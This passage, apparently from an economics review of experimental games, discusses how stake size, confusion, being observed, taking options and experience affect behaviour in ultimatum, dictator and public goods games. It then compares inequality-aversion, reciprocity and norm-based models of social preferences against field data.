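Neither experiment produced enough very low offers to show whether people would refuse a small share of a very large sum. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) got more low offers by explaining to proposers in eight Indian villages why a responder who wants money should accept almost anything. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) report in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* that 88 per cent of these offers were below 30 per cent of the stake. The largest stake, 20,000 rupees, was equal to 1,600 hours' pay.

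| Country | Stake | Offers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak Republic (offers below half) | 2.5 hours' pay | 26 |
| | 12.5 hours' pay | 16 |
| | 62.5 hours' pay | 14 |
| Indonesia (all offers, second round) | 2 days' spending | 31 |
| | 18 days' spending | 9 |
| | 3 months' spending | 10 |
| India (mostly offers below 30%) | 1.6 hours' pay | 46 |
| | 16 hours' pay | 36 |
| | 160 hours' pay | 20 |
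| | 1,600 hours' pay | 0 |

The Indian figures are for players who received no extra wealth from the experimenters. Across the whole experiment, responders refused one of 24 offers at the largest stake, according to the blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015). With so few decisions, the true refusal rate could be as high as a fifth, but it was clearly much lower than at small stakes.

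These results show that people will give up only so much money to refuse an unfair offer. They still contradict pure self-interest, which predicts no refusals at any stake. When the stake was 160 hours' pay, refusing a fifth of it meant giving up about four days' wages, and one in five of the Indian responders refused their offers.

Offers hardly change with the size of the stakes. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons covering 3,233 people. Ultimatum offers were only 0.02 standard deviations lower at high stakes (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). This may be because proposers expect fewer refusals at high stakes but also fear them more. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues did find that offers fell as the stake rose, but it compared separate experiments, whereas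 Larney and colleagues used only experiments that varied the stake themselves.

In the dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse the offer, gifts were 0.14 standard deviations lower at high stakes. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the stake, that is about 3 percentage points. The high stakes in these experiments were typically only 4.5 times the low ones, and the effect seems to grow with the gap. Larney and colleagues' fitted line implies a fall of 0.44 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points, when the stake rises a hundredfold. But that estimate depends heavily on one Bangladeshi study with 90 participants, in which gifts fell sharply in one version of the game and not at all in the other.

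People keep giving when the sums are large. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people to promise part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. Many promised everything when the prize was 5 euros, but almost nobody did when it was 1,000 euros, a month's salary for people of their age. They still promised about 20 per cent of the larger prize on average. Most would not win, so the expected cost of a promise was lower than the amount promised.

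Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, studied 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States who each received 10,000 dollars from two wealthy donors. The recipients spent more than 6,400 dollars on average on things that benefited others, including nearly 1,700 on charity. The 6,400-dollar figure is not comparable with a gift in a dictator game, because it includes spending on people the recipients knew. The recipients were also taking part in a study and had just received a remarkable gift themselves.

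Stakes cannot account for much of the difference between societies. In the second field round, the stake was about a day's local wage everywhere, so refusing a tenth of it meant giving up the pay for roughly the same amount of work. Yet refusal rates for such offers ranged from under 15 to over 60 per cent. In India, a hundredfold increase in the stake lowered refusals by only 27 percentage points. A day's wage may matter more to a poor household than to a rich one, but the 10,000-dollar gifts provide little evidence that this affects generosity. Big Think, a news site, reports that the money equalled about 10 per cent of a year's income for recipients in the rich countries and 125 per cent for those in the poorer ones. Both groups spent similar amounts on others, though those in the rich countries gave more to charity.

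### Misunderstanding

A selfish player who understands the public goods game contributes nothing, but one who misunderstands it may contribute because he thinks it will earn him money. Since nobody can contribute less than nothing, any mistake that changes a selfish player's contribution looks like generosity.

Burton-Chellew and West (2013) ran an ordinary public goods game but hid the other players from some participants. The researchers told them only that they could put money into a "black box", which would return an amount according to a mathematical rule. These participants contributed about as much as people who knew that their money benefited others. Contributions were lower in a further group, to whom the researchers made the benefit to others more obvious.

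In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), participants knew that they were playing with computers and that no other person would gain. They filled in the kind of table that Weber and colleagues used. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, roughly the same share as when people play with each other. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game, although all participants had answered control questions beforehand.

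A player who matches a computer's contributions cannot be doing so out of fairness to the computer, so the tables alone cannot prove that players want to return cooperation. The result does not show, however, that everyone who matches human partners is confused.

Two later experiments suggest otherwise. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. These players contributed about as much as players who were not told, and their tables were similar. If people contributed by mistake, correcting the mistake should have reduced their contributions.

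In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer ten questions about the incentives correctly before playing. People then contributed more with human partners than with computers, and the mix of free riders and conditional cooperators also differed. This suggests that concern for others increases contributions, whatever the reason people contribute when playing with computers. Wang and colleagues think that people may apply social norms even to machines.

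Critics disputed how well these players had understood the game. Wang's team asked players how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others contributed 30 units in total, and at most 4 per cent answered wrongly. They also asked a question from the 2016 study, whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. The answer is no, because contributing nothing always earns a player the most. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), the critics point out that 74 per cent got this question wrong in the second experiment, after passing the quiz. They also cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40 per cent misunderstood a question similar to Wang's, and confused people behaved differently from the rest.

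Neither question is perfect. A player can correctly answer "nothing" for one case without seeing that it holds for every case. A player can also fail the older question by reading it too quickly, since the others' contributions do affect how much she earns, but not which choice earns her the most. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang's team ran no comparison group that received the usual, shorter instructions, so nobody can tell whether the ten questions reduced confusion. In their replies to both critiques, Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

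Another 2024 article, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* by Struwe, Blanco and Walker, raises a different doubt. It reports on public goods games in which people decide only once. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. People who want others to benefit should usually give more when giving does more good, but participants did not reliably contribute more when each unit returned more to the group.

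Confusion may therefore account for a good part of the contributions in public goods games. It is a poor explanation of dictator gifts, since a person dividing coins with someone else can hardly fail to see who gets what. Confusion could also affect comparisons between societies. The field researchers checked whether players could work out everyone's earnings in examples, but a player who can do this may still not know which choice earns the most. People who are unsure what to do may pick a middling amount, which could be why so few Aché and Tsimane players contributed nothing or everything.

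In the second field round, better-educated populations tended to refuse more often in the ultimatum game. If refusals were mistakes caused by confusion, they should have been most common where people had the least schooling.

### Being watched

A selfish player in a dictator game might give something to avoid looking mean in front of the researcher, who can usually see each choice. In a double-blind game, not even the researcher can find out who gave what.

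Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) ran a well-known anonymous dictator game. Each dictator went off alone with an envelope of ten one-dollar notes and ten blank slips of paper, kept as many notes as they liked, and left ten notes or slips in total for the receiver. Some envelopes held only blank slips from the start, so an envelope without money did not show that its dictator had kept everything. Nearly two-thirds of the dictators left nothing, far more than in the researchers' ordinary games. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) later found no such effect of anonymity in similar games. Anonymity seems to matter less in the ultimatum game, and Henrich (2000), writing on the Machiguenga, lists it among the things that make little difference to the results.

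Lesorogol and Ensminger, two researchers from the second field round, compared double-blind dictator games in Africa and the United States and concluded that the experimenter's influence differed between the two. Experimenter effects therefore may not cancel out when researchers compare societies.

*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports on dictator games with 7,978 people, in which the researchers varied whether strangers could observe the choice and whether the dictator learned how it would affect the other person. Being observed made almost no difference, but people were more generous when the researchers told them the consequences than when they could avoid finding out. Molho and colleagues attribute much of the giving to guilt, which a person can feel when nobody is looking. Some people evidently prefer not to know the consequences,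 but a payoff maximiser would have no reason to avoid this information, since it does not affect their earnings.

Other studies also found little evidence that being observed makes people more generous. Dwyer and colleagues asked half of the people who received 10,000 dollars to report their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both halves were similarly generous. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, found that people in an online dictator game gave no more when they saw eyes than when they saw a neutral picture, and gave less than people who saw flowers. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, also failed to reproduce earlier evidence that a picture of eyes makes people give more.

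Being watched by people who matter to the player differs from being watched by strangers, because a neighbour's opinion has consequences that a stranger's lacks. The review *Why humans might help strangers* concludes that people usually cooperate more in public than in anonymous games. It also suggests that people may behave as if someone might be watching even when nobody is, because being caught acting selfishly once can harm them more than a little unnecessary kindness.

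Knowing one's partners does not always increase cooperation, however. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a one-shot public goods game played in groups of four in Namibian villages. In some groups, players sat together and knew who their partners were, while in others they knew only that their three partners were among 11 people in the room. Individual contributions stayed secret in both cases, and players who knew their partners contributed less. Players in field experiments who guessed their partners' identities would therefore not necessarily have given more.

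Fear of exposure would be strongest in small communities, where gossip travels fast and a promise of anonymity is hardest to believe. If this fear explained the differences between societies, people in small camps should give the most. But the Hadza, whose camps have about 33 people, were among the least generous players of the dictator game in the second round. Mistrust of the researchers could still vary from place to place for other reasons.

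### Letting people take

Dictators respond to the choices experimenters offer them as well as to being watched. List (2007) gave both players 5 dollars and the dictator another 5, any part of which he could pass on. About 70 per cent of dictators gave something. When the dictator could also take 1 dollar from the other player, about a third gave something, and when he could take all 5, about a tenth did. Bardsley (2008) likewise found that an option to take money could lead dictators to take rather than give.

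A person who cares only about the final division of the money should not react this way. If she prefers giving 1 dollar to giving nothing because giving nothing seems too mean, the chance to take a dollar should not tempt her, since that is meaner still. The most likely explanation is that people judge a choice partly by the alternatives. Giving nothing is the worst thing they can do when they can only give, but it looks quite decent when they can also take.

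Pure self-interest does not explain this result either, since a payoff maximiser would have taken all 5 dollars, whereas List's dictators took about half of that on average.

How the money is described to players also matters. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments in which the money starts with the receiver and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators left receivers with more than they would have given in the ordinary game. This is consistent with List's result, because money that starts with someone else seems to belong to them, as the money in Stoop's envelopes did. People appear to follow ideas about ownership and decent behaviour, not a fixed preference for a particular division.

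A dictator's gift of 26 per cent therefore does not measure how much of a windfall that person would give in other circumstances. But dictators in both field rounds could only give, so the available choices cannot by themselves explain why some societies gave more than others. Adding a chance to take could change the ranking of societies, because people in some places might react to it more strongly than others.

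### Experience

When people play a public goods game without punishment for about ten rounds, they usually start by contributing about half of their money and then contribute less and less. The economist Ken Binmore sees this as evidence for self-interest. In *Economic man – or straw man?*, a 2005 commentary on the first field round, he objected to the claim that the games had refuted standard economics.

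Binmore argues that economic theory describes people who have had the chance to learn and have enough money at stake to make learning worthwhile. Beginners fall back on habits that serve them well in daily life, where they meet the same people again and a bad reputation harms them. With practice, they learn that these habits lose them money in the laboratory and drop them. On this view, one-shot games with first-time players measure habits from daily life, and falling contributions show people learning to maximise income.

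Contributions can also fall even when no one is learning which choice earns more. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute whatever the other three averaged in the previous round, while the fourth always contributes nothing. If the three start at 10, each sees an average of (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 and contributes that next. Their contributions keep shrinking by a third every round, to 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0. The three players fully understand the game and would keep contributing in a group without the free rider.

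Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested whether contributions fall because people match what others contribute or because they learn what pays. Matching requires seeing others' contributions, and learning requires seeing one's own earnings, so they varied what 616 Swiss participants saw between rounds. Information about earnings lowered contributions more. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games. The two explanations predict different rates of decline, and the actual rates fitted learning from earnings better.

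But learning cannot fully explain the decline in contributions. Granulo and colleagues also had their players repeat the game, and those who knew the income-maximising choice from the start did not contribute less. If contributions fell only because people discovered this choice, these players should have begun close to zero. Contributions also rise sharply again when an experimenter stops a game and restarts it with the same people, who are unlikely to have forgotten what they learned. This happens even when people know that their partners are computers, which is evidence against explaining it as a fresh attempt at cooperation. Both processes probably contribute to the decline, but researchers still dispute how much each does.

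In the ultimatum game, there is less sign that experience makes people selfish. Slonim and Roth found that over ten rounds, responders refused offers of most sizes about as often in later rounds as in earlier ones, although accepting the money requires no insight into anyone else's behaviour. Proposers did learn how much responders would tolerate. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment by List and Cherry (2000) in which refusals became rarer with practice when the stake was 400 dollars but not when it was 20.

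Experience also widens the differences between groups, as it did in the four-city comparison of 1991. In Slonim and Roth's explanation, proposers in a city where people accept slightly lower offers learn to offer slightly less, so the gaps between cities grow over the rounds. Practice can therefore strengthen an existing local difference, though it does not explain where the difference came from.

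Binmore's account allows for such differences, because beginners in different societies bring different habits to the game, but it has more trouble explaining which societies give more. People in Accra and Sanquianga buy most of their food and have far more practice with money and strangers than the Hadza, who buy none. If this experience taught people to maximise income, people in Accra and Sanquianga should have given less than the Hadza, but they gave more than one and a half times as much.

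## Which models of choice survive the data

Calling a player "selfish and rational" assumes that her choices are consistent, that she tries to earn as much as she can, and that she expects other people to do the same. The games give little reason to doubt that people's choices are consistent, but they count against the other two assumptions, and economists have proposed several models to replace them.

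### Consistency, income and expectations

In his commentary on the first field round, Binmore objected that economics assumes only that people's choices are consistent. If a person's choices don't contradict each other, an economist can describe her as maximising something, called utility. Utility need not be money, and Binmore thinks how far people maximise their income is a question for experiments.

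People can be generous and still choose consistently. Andreoni and Miller (2002) had people divide money in a series of dictator games in which the receiver got sometimes more and sometimes less than a dollar for each dollar given up. Most people's choices fitted some utility function, and for many of them that function gave weight to the other player's money.

Henrich and his co-authors accepted this point in their reply to Binmore. They use "rational" to mean consistent, and they say their findings don't bear on rationality in that sense. But consistency alone predicts nothing about the ultimatum game, since someone who refuses every offer below half is consistent. Economists also have to assume something about what people want, and Henrich and his co-authors argue that textbooks and journals usually assume selfishness without comment. They quote the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote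 in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest." The two sides disagree here mainly about what economists habitually assume.

Binmore also argues that even if both players want only money and know this about each other, the proposer won't necessarily offer next to nothing, because any division of the stake can be a Nash equilibrium. He adds that people who have settled near one of these equilibria may stay there for a long time. If every proposer offers half, for example, a responder who would refuse a fifth never has to do so, so her willingness to refuse never loses her money and she has no reason to change. Binmore therefore thinks the ultimatum game is a poor test of whether experienced players maximise income. He prefers the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

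This is a good explanation of why equal offers might persist among selfish people. It is a weaker explanation of actual refusals, such as the frequent ones among the Hadza, because responders lose money each time they refuse a positive offer.

Henrich and his co-authors describe a choice as the product of preferences, beliefs and constraints (what the rules allow), which separates what players want from what they expect. A public goods contribution depends on all three, so Weber and colleagues had to measure beliefs separately. The choices of dictators and responders depend less on beliefs, so they are better evidence of preferences. But Henrich and colleagues point out that nothing in the dictator game pushes a player towards a particular amount, so small changes in the setting affect dictator gifts more than they affect ultimatum offers.

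### A dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known alternative to pure self-interest. They assume that some people are selfish and others are averse to inequality, disliking it when others have more than they do and, usually less strongly, when they have more than others. With two players, a person's utility is

own payoff − α × (the amount by which the other player is ahead), or

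own payoff − β × (the amount by which she herself is ahead).

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α measures something like envy and β something like guilt. They assume that β is never larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. If β were 1 or more, a person would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over someone else by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

Take a responder who is offered a share s of the stake, where s is less than half. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer keeps 1 − s, so he is ahead by 1 − 2s and her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she refuses, both have nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts only if

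s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with α at one third refuses any offer below 20 per cent of the stake, and one with α at 0.75 refuses anything below 30 per cent. However large α is, the threshold stays below half. She refuses low offers because doing so leaves both players equal and she gives up little money.

A dictator is usually ahead, so his choice depends on β. If he gives a share s, his utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s). Each dollar he gives costs him $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 2β to him. He gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

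With three players, the model averages the comparisons with the other two. Suppose that a divider keeps all of a stake of 100, the receiver has nothing and the onlooker has 50. If the onlooker does nothing, the divider is 50 ahead of her and she is 50 ahead of the receiver, so her utility is

50 − (α/2) × 50 − (β/2) × 50 = 50 − 25α − 25β.

If she pays 10 to take 30 from the divider, the three end with 70, 0 and 40, and her utility is

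40 − (α/2) × 30 − (β/2) × 40 = 40 − 15α − 20β.

She punishes if the second figure is larger, which requires 10α + 5β > 10, or α + β/2 > 1. The same condition applies to any gift up to 30. At a gift of 40 she punishes only if α is above 2, and she never punishes an equal split.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a mixture of types that roughly fitted the results of ultimatum games played by students, and they used a simpler mixture in later work on contracts. The table shows what each type should do in the three games.

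| α | β | Refuses offers below (%) | Punishes a divider who gives nothing | Gift as dictator | Share of people, 1999 (%) | Share of people, later work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | No | Nothing | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | No | Nothing | 30 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 33 | Yes | Half | 30 | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 40 | Yes | Half | – | 40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 44 | Yes | Half | 10 | – |

### The model and the field data

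The 1999 mixture predicts that 70 per cent of people will refuse an offer of 10 per cent, that 40 per cent will punish a divider who gives nothing, and that dictators will give 20 per cent of the stake on average. Rates of refusal and punishment varied too widely across the societies in the second field round for any single mixture to fit them all. The model can accommodate this variation only if α and β are distributed differently in each society, and it does not explain why they would be.

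Several results still do not fit the model when the mixture is allowed to vary. The clearest is in the dictator game, where the model allows only gifts of nothing or half. The most common Hadza gift in the first round was 10 per cent, and many gifts in the other societies also fell between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem in student data, citing an experiment in which about 60 per cent of dictators gave an amount in that range.

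Their remedy is to let guilt grow faster than the gap. If a dictator's guilt is b times the square of his lead, measured as a share of the stake, his utility is (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s)², and his best gift is

s = 1/2 − 1/(8b).

A b of 0.31 gives a gift of about 10 per cent, and a b of 0.63 gives one of about 30 per cent. Under this formula nobody gives exactly half, because the last small step towards equality removes almost no guilt. Yet equal gifts were common among the Orma and in Missouri. A model that combines constant and growing guilt can produce both unequal and equal gifts, but it requires fitting another number for each person.

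Refusals of hyperfair offers, which occurred in several societies, are a more serious difficulty. Accepting a share s above half gives a responder utility s − β(2s − 1), which is positive for every β below 1, so she should never refuse. To refuse the whole stake she would need a β above 1, and to refuse 60 per cent she would need one above 3. Allowing such values would at least explain why refusals became more common as offers rose towards the whole stake. It would not explain why some Sursurunga and Hadza responders refused an equal split, which involves no inequality.

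The model also has trouble with people who tolerate unfairness to themselves but punish it when others suffer it. In Isanga, fewer than 15 per cent of responders refused an offer of 10 per cent, so more than 85 per cent must have had an α of 0.125 or less. Even if their β was almost 1, α + β/2 would be less than 0.63, and the model predicts that they would never punish as onlookers. At most 15 per cent of Isanga onlookers should therefore have punished anyone. Since a minimum acceptable gift cannot exceed half the stake, the average minimum should have been below 7.5 per cent, but it was 31 per cent. The model fails in the same way for the Samburu and the Shuar, whose averages were 19 per cent.

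This is even stranger given what each choice cost. An Isanga responder who refused 10 lost 10 and took 90 from the proposer. An onlooker who punished also lost 10 but took only 30 from the divider, so refusing reduced inequality more for the same cost. The two games mostly had different players, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap this large. Assuming that onlookers compare themselves only with the divider doesn't help, because they would still need an α above 0.5 to punish.

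In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player in the public goods game contributes nothing, whatever she expects of others, if β plus the return on each unit contributed is less than 1. The Tsimane and the Orma faced a return of 0.5, so this condition holds for 60 per cent of people in the model's 1999 mixture of types. Yet only 5 per cent of Tsimane players and none of the Orma contributed nothing. Fehr and Schmidt could reply that their model describes behaviour after people have had time to learn, since they fitted it to the last rounds of repeated games, in which 73 per cent of students contributed nothing. The field players played only once, so the model may not have been built to predict their choices.

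Fehr and Schmidt suggested having the same people play several games to test whether a person's α and β from one game predict their choices in another. Experimenters have since done this with an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The model predicted the group's average behaviour better than it predicted individuals' choices. It seems to capture different motives in different games, and these motives are only loosely related within a person.

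### Kindness and intentions

People might refuse a low offer because they dislike ending up with less than the other player or because they resent being treated badly. Rabin (1993) models the second motive. In this model, players want to help those who mean well by them and hurt those who don't. They judge an action by comparing the payoff it gives them with a fair payoff, which is midway between the most and the least that the other player could reasonably have given them.

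The mathematics is harder than in ordinary game theory because a person's utility depends on what she thinks the other player intended, and therefore on what she thinks the other player expected of her. Rabin's version covers only two players who move at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt point out that it predicts poorly when one player moves first. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it implies that the second player might cooperate even after the first has defected, which hardly anybody does. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, and Falk and Fischbacher, later developed versions that avoid this problem.

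Blount (1995) shows that intentions matter. Some responders received an offer that the proposer had chosen, and others received one that a random device had picked. Some people refused unequal offers even from the random device, which suggests that they dislike inequality. But responders demanded more when the proposer had chosen, which suggests resentment as well. Fehr and Schmidt accept this evidence and propose interpreting their parameters α and β as including a reaction to intentions.

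Charness and Rabin (2002) also challenged inequality aversion. They ran 29 games and allocation tasks with about 220 students. In one task, a student could give each player 400, or take 375 and give the other player 750. Half of the students chose the second option, giving up 25 so that the other player could gain 350. In Fehr and Schmidt's model nobody would do this, because the student loses money and also falls behind the other player.

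The model that Charness and Rabin propose instead has a person care about the worst-off player and about the total:

utility = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × sum of payoffs].

Here λ is the weight she puts on everybody's welfare, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off player and the total. If δ is one half, she gives up the 25 when λ exceeds one seventh. A person with these preferences never wants to reduce anyone's payoff, so the model cannot explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin therefore let players withdraw their goodwill from someone who has behaved badly and, if necessary, reduce that person's payoff.

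Reciprocity explains only part of the field evidence. A dictator has received no kindness to return, so reciprocity cannot explain his gift. An onlooker who punishes has not been harmed, so reciprocity explains her punishment only if we also assume that she acts on the receiver's behalf. Reciprocity also predicts that a responder will accept an offer of 80 per cent, but some responders reject such offers.

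Rabin's model could fit the differences between societies only if the idea of a fair payoff also varied. In the ultimatum game, his midpoint is about half the stake wherever people play, so the model predicts that a Machiguenga responder would resent an offer of 15 per cent. Yet the Machiguenga appeared to see nothing hostile in such offers.

### What people think they ought to do

A more flexible approach replaces the equal split with whatever a person regards as her fair share. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) studied this with Norwegian students who first invested money at rates of return set by luck and then divided the joint proceeds. According to estimates reported in Fehr and Charness's (2024) survey *Social Preferences*, about 44 per cent of the students thought that everybody should get the same, 38 per cent that shares should be proportional to what each had invested, and 18 per cent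 that each should keep what their own investment had earned, luck included. Someone who gives nothing may therefore believe that this is fair.

Nobody in the field games had earned the money, so none of these principles obviously justifies an offer of 15 per cent. But Machiguenga responders saw their role as just bad luck, which is close to the view of the students who accepted inequalities caused by luck. People who regard luck differently could therefore behave differently in games with identical payoffs.

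Norm-based models place the standard in the group. For the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), people follow a social norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and think that others expect it of them. If either belief fails, the same person may ignore the norm without any change in her character. In a simplified version of her model, a responder who is offered less than the norm F has utility

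s − k × (F − s),

where k is how much she cares about the norm. She accepts if s is at least kF/(1 + k). When F is one half and k equals 2α, this is exactly the threshold in the model of Fehr and Schmidt, so aversion to inequality looks the same as attachment to a norm of equal division. The formulas differ once F varies. With k at 1, a responder refuses offers below 25 per cent where the norm is half, and below 12.5 per cent where the norm is a quarter.

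If norms differ between societies, people in two societies can refuse different offers even when they care equally about norms. Different norms can also explain the results from Isanga, if people there believe that an onlooker should defend others but that a responder should take what she is given. They can explain the results from the Au and the Gnau too, if a person there is not supposed to accept more than she can repay.

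This flexibility is also the main weakness of norm-based models. Binmore and the economist Avner Shaked favour explaining play by the norms people bring into the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply that nobody has listed the possible norms or said which one a given experiment will bring to mind. A researcher could therefore explain any result by naming a suitable norm afterwards.

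In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) describe a choice to participants, who rate how socially appropriate each option is and are paid if their rating matches the most common one. This gives participants a reason to report what they think the group believes. In their model, a player's utility is her money plus γ times the appropriateness of her choice, where γ is how much she cares about behaving properly. The ratings helped to predict how giving changed between versions of the dictator game, and γ stayed fairly constant across experiments.

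If γ were also similar across societies, differences in the ratings alone would have to explain the differences in play. Testing this would require collecting ratings from the Hadza, the Gusii and the others before they play. Neither field round did this. The closest evidence is from the test in which Tsimane villagers guessed the most common local gift.

Measuring norms does not explain how players decide which norm applies. Henrich and colleagues note that when experimenters describe an ultimatum game as a seller naming a price to a buyer, offers are lower and responders are apparently more willing to accept them. The payoffs are the same, so a model based on payoffs alone would need a different α for buyers.

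In their reply to the commentaries, Henrich and his co-authors suggest that some groups could not connect the game to anything familiar. People without a relevant norm would have no reason to turn down free money, which might be why people in several societies accepted almost any offer. Proposers there would also disagree more about what to offer. Offers did vary more within societies that traded less, with a correlation of −0.75 between market integration and the spread of offers. However, most players, when asked afterwards, did not link the game to anything in their lives. Henrich and his co-authors concede that the data cannot distinguish between general dispositions and norms for particular situations.

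### The dispute over parameters

Binmore and Shaked also attacked the way Fehr and Schmidt tested their model. The quarrel began in March 2005, when Shaked emailed a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked 2005), to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked (2010), *Experimental economics*, later used inequity aversion as a case study of what they saw as loose standards in the field.

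Binmore and Shaked's most substantial complaint is about the mixtures of types in the table above. Fehr and Schmidt had said that the 1999 mixture matched ultimatum games and then used it to explain other games. Binmore and Shaked object that other mixtures also fit the ultimatum data, and that Fehr and Schmidt changed their mixture when they turned to experiments on contracts.

Fehr and Schmidt reply that they never claimed to have estimated the mixture, only to have made a rough first check of whether one set of preferences could fit several games. They reduced four types to two because the contract games were too laborious to solve with four, and they used the same two types in all three papers on contracts. They add that the contract experiments were never meant to test the model.

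The change altered the model's predictions, though. Under the 1999 mixture, 70 per cent of responders refuse a fifth of the stake, and under the later one 40 per cent do. Among students in experiments, about half refuse. The later mixture also gives a selfish proposer nearly the same return from two very different offers. He earns 60 per cent of the stake by offering 40 per cent, which everyone accepts, and almost as much on average by offering next to nothing, which 60 per cent accept. Binmore and Shaked are right that neither mixture deserves much confidence as a description of real people. Their criticism matters less for the model's general results, such as its prediction for competitive markets, which hold for any mixture.

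In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) defended the experimental evidence that people care about others and called Binmore and Shaked's critique "deeply flawed." In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked complained that neither reply had disputed their facts. They said they accepted that social preferences and norms are real, but objected to the quality of the evidence.

Later research has replaced the chosen numbers with estimates. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.47 and an average β of 0.33. A person with exactly these values would refuse offers below 24 per cent of the stake and give nothing as a dictator.

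The averages support Fehr and Schmidt's general idea, but the details fit it less well. About 40 per cent of the estimates of α were zero or negative, meaning that people did not mind being behind, or even liked the other player's gain. Where studies estimated both α and β, α was larger in only about 40 per cent of cases, although the 1999 model assumes that α is never smaller than β. Games against an opponent also produce a higher α and a lower β than simple decisions about dividing money, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect the situation and not only the people in it.

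### How many people are selfish?

Fehr and Charness conclude that most people have some social preference and that purely self-interested people are a minority. Much of their evidence comes from a test in which a person repeatedly chooses between an equal division and alternatives that raise or lower the other player's payoff at various costs. The pattern of choices shows whether she values the other player's payoff when she is ahead, when she is behind, always or never.

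| People tested | Selfish (%) | Averse to inequality (%) | Altruistic (%) | Envious or spiteful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (5 samples, Austria, Poland, Germany) | 29–58 | 7–12 | 28–50 | 2–10 |
| General population, Denmark | 20 | 23 | 47 | 9 |
| General population, United States | 17 | 42 | 28 | 8 |
| General population, Germany (2016) | 5 | 65 | 13 | 14 |

Students are much more often selfish than other adults, which fits their smaller gifts in dictator games. Germany and Denmark differ greatly although they are neighbours. Researchers got similar figures when they repeated the test with the German panel in 2018, so the German result is probably not due to chance in a single session.

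The size of the selfish minority depends on how much it costs to help or hurt someone in the test. A person who will pay a little to do so counts as unselfish, even if she would not pay much. Fehr and Charness defend this because everyday favours often require little sacrifice. But someone classed as altruistic might still keep most of a day's wage. All the samples come from Europe and the United States, so we cannot tell from them how common each type is among the Tsimane or the Gusii.

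### Where self-interest still predicts well

Self-interest predicts behaviour well in competitive markets, even if selfish people are a minority. In the four-city experiment of 1991, proposers who competed for one responder eventually offered her almost everything. Competition among responders lowers offers instead. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) in which one proposer made an offer to five responders, and one of those who accepted was picked at random. By the fifth round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent.

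The inequality model predicts this from people who would refuse such an offer on their own. Suppose that a proposer offers 3 out of 100 to two responders, and that one of them expects the other to accept. If she refuses, the proposer still keeps 97 and the other responder gets 3, so her utility is

0 − (α/2) × (97 + 3) = −50α.

If she accepts and chance picks her, it is

3 − (α/2) × 94 − (β/2) × 3 = 3 − 47α − 1.5β.

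Accepting is better by 3 + 3α − 1.5β, which is positive for any β below 1 and grows with α, her dislike of being behind. Refusing appeals to her only if she expects the other responder to refuse too, since then nobody would get anything. If 30 per cent of responders are selfish on average, the chance that at least one of five will accept any offer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Fehr and Charness cite an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009) which confirms that responders' expectations about each other drive much of their behaviour.

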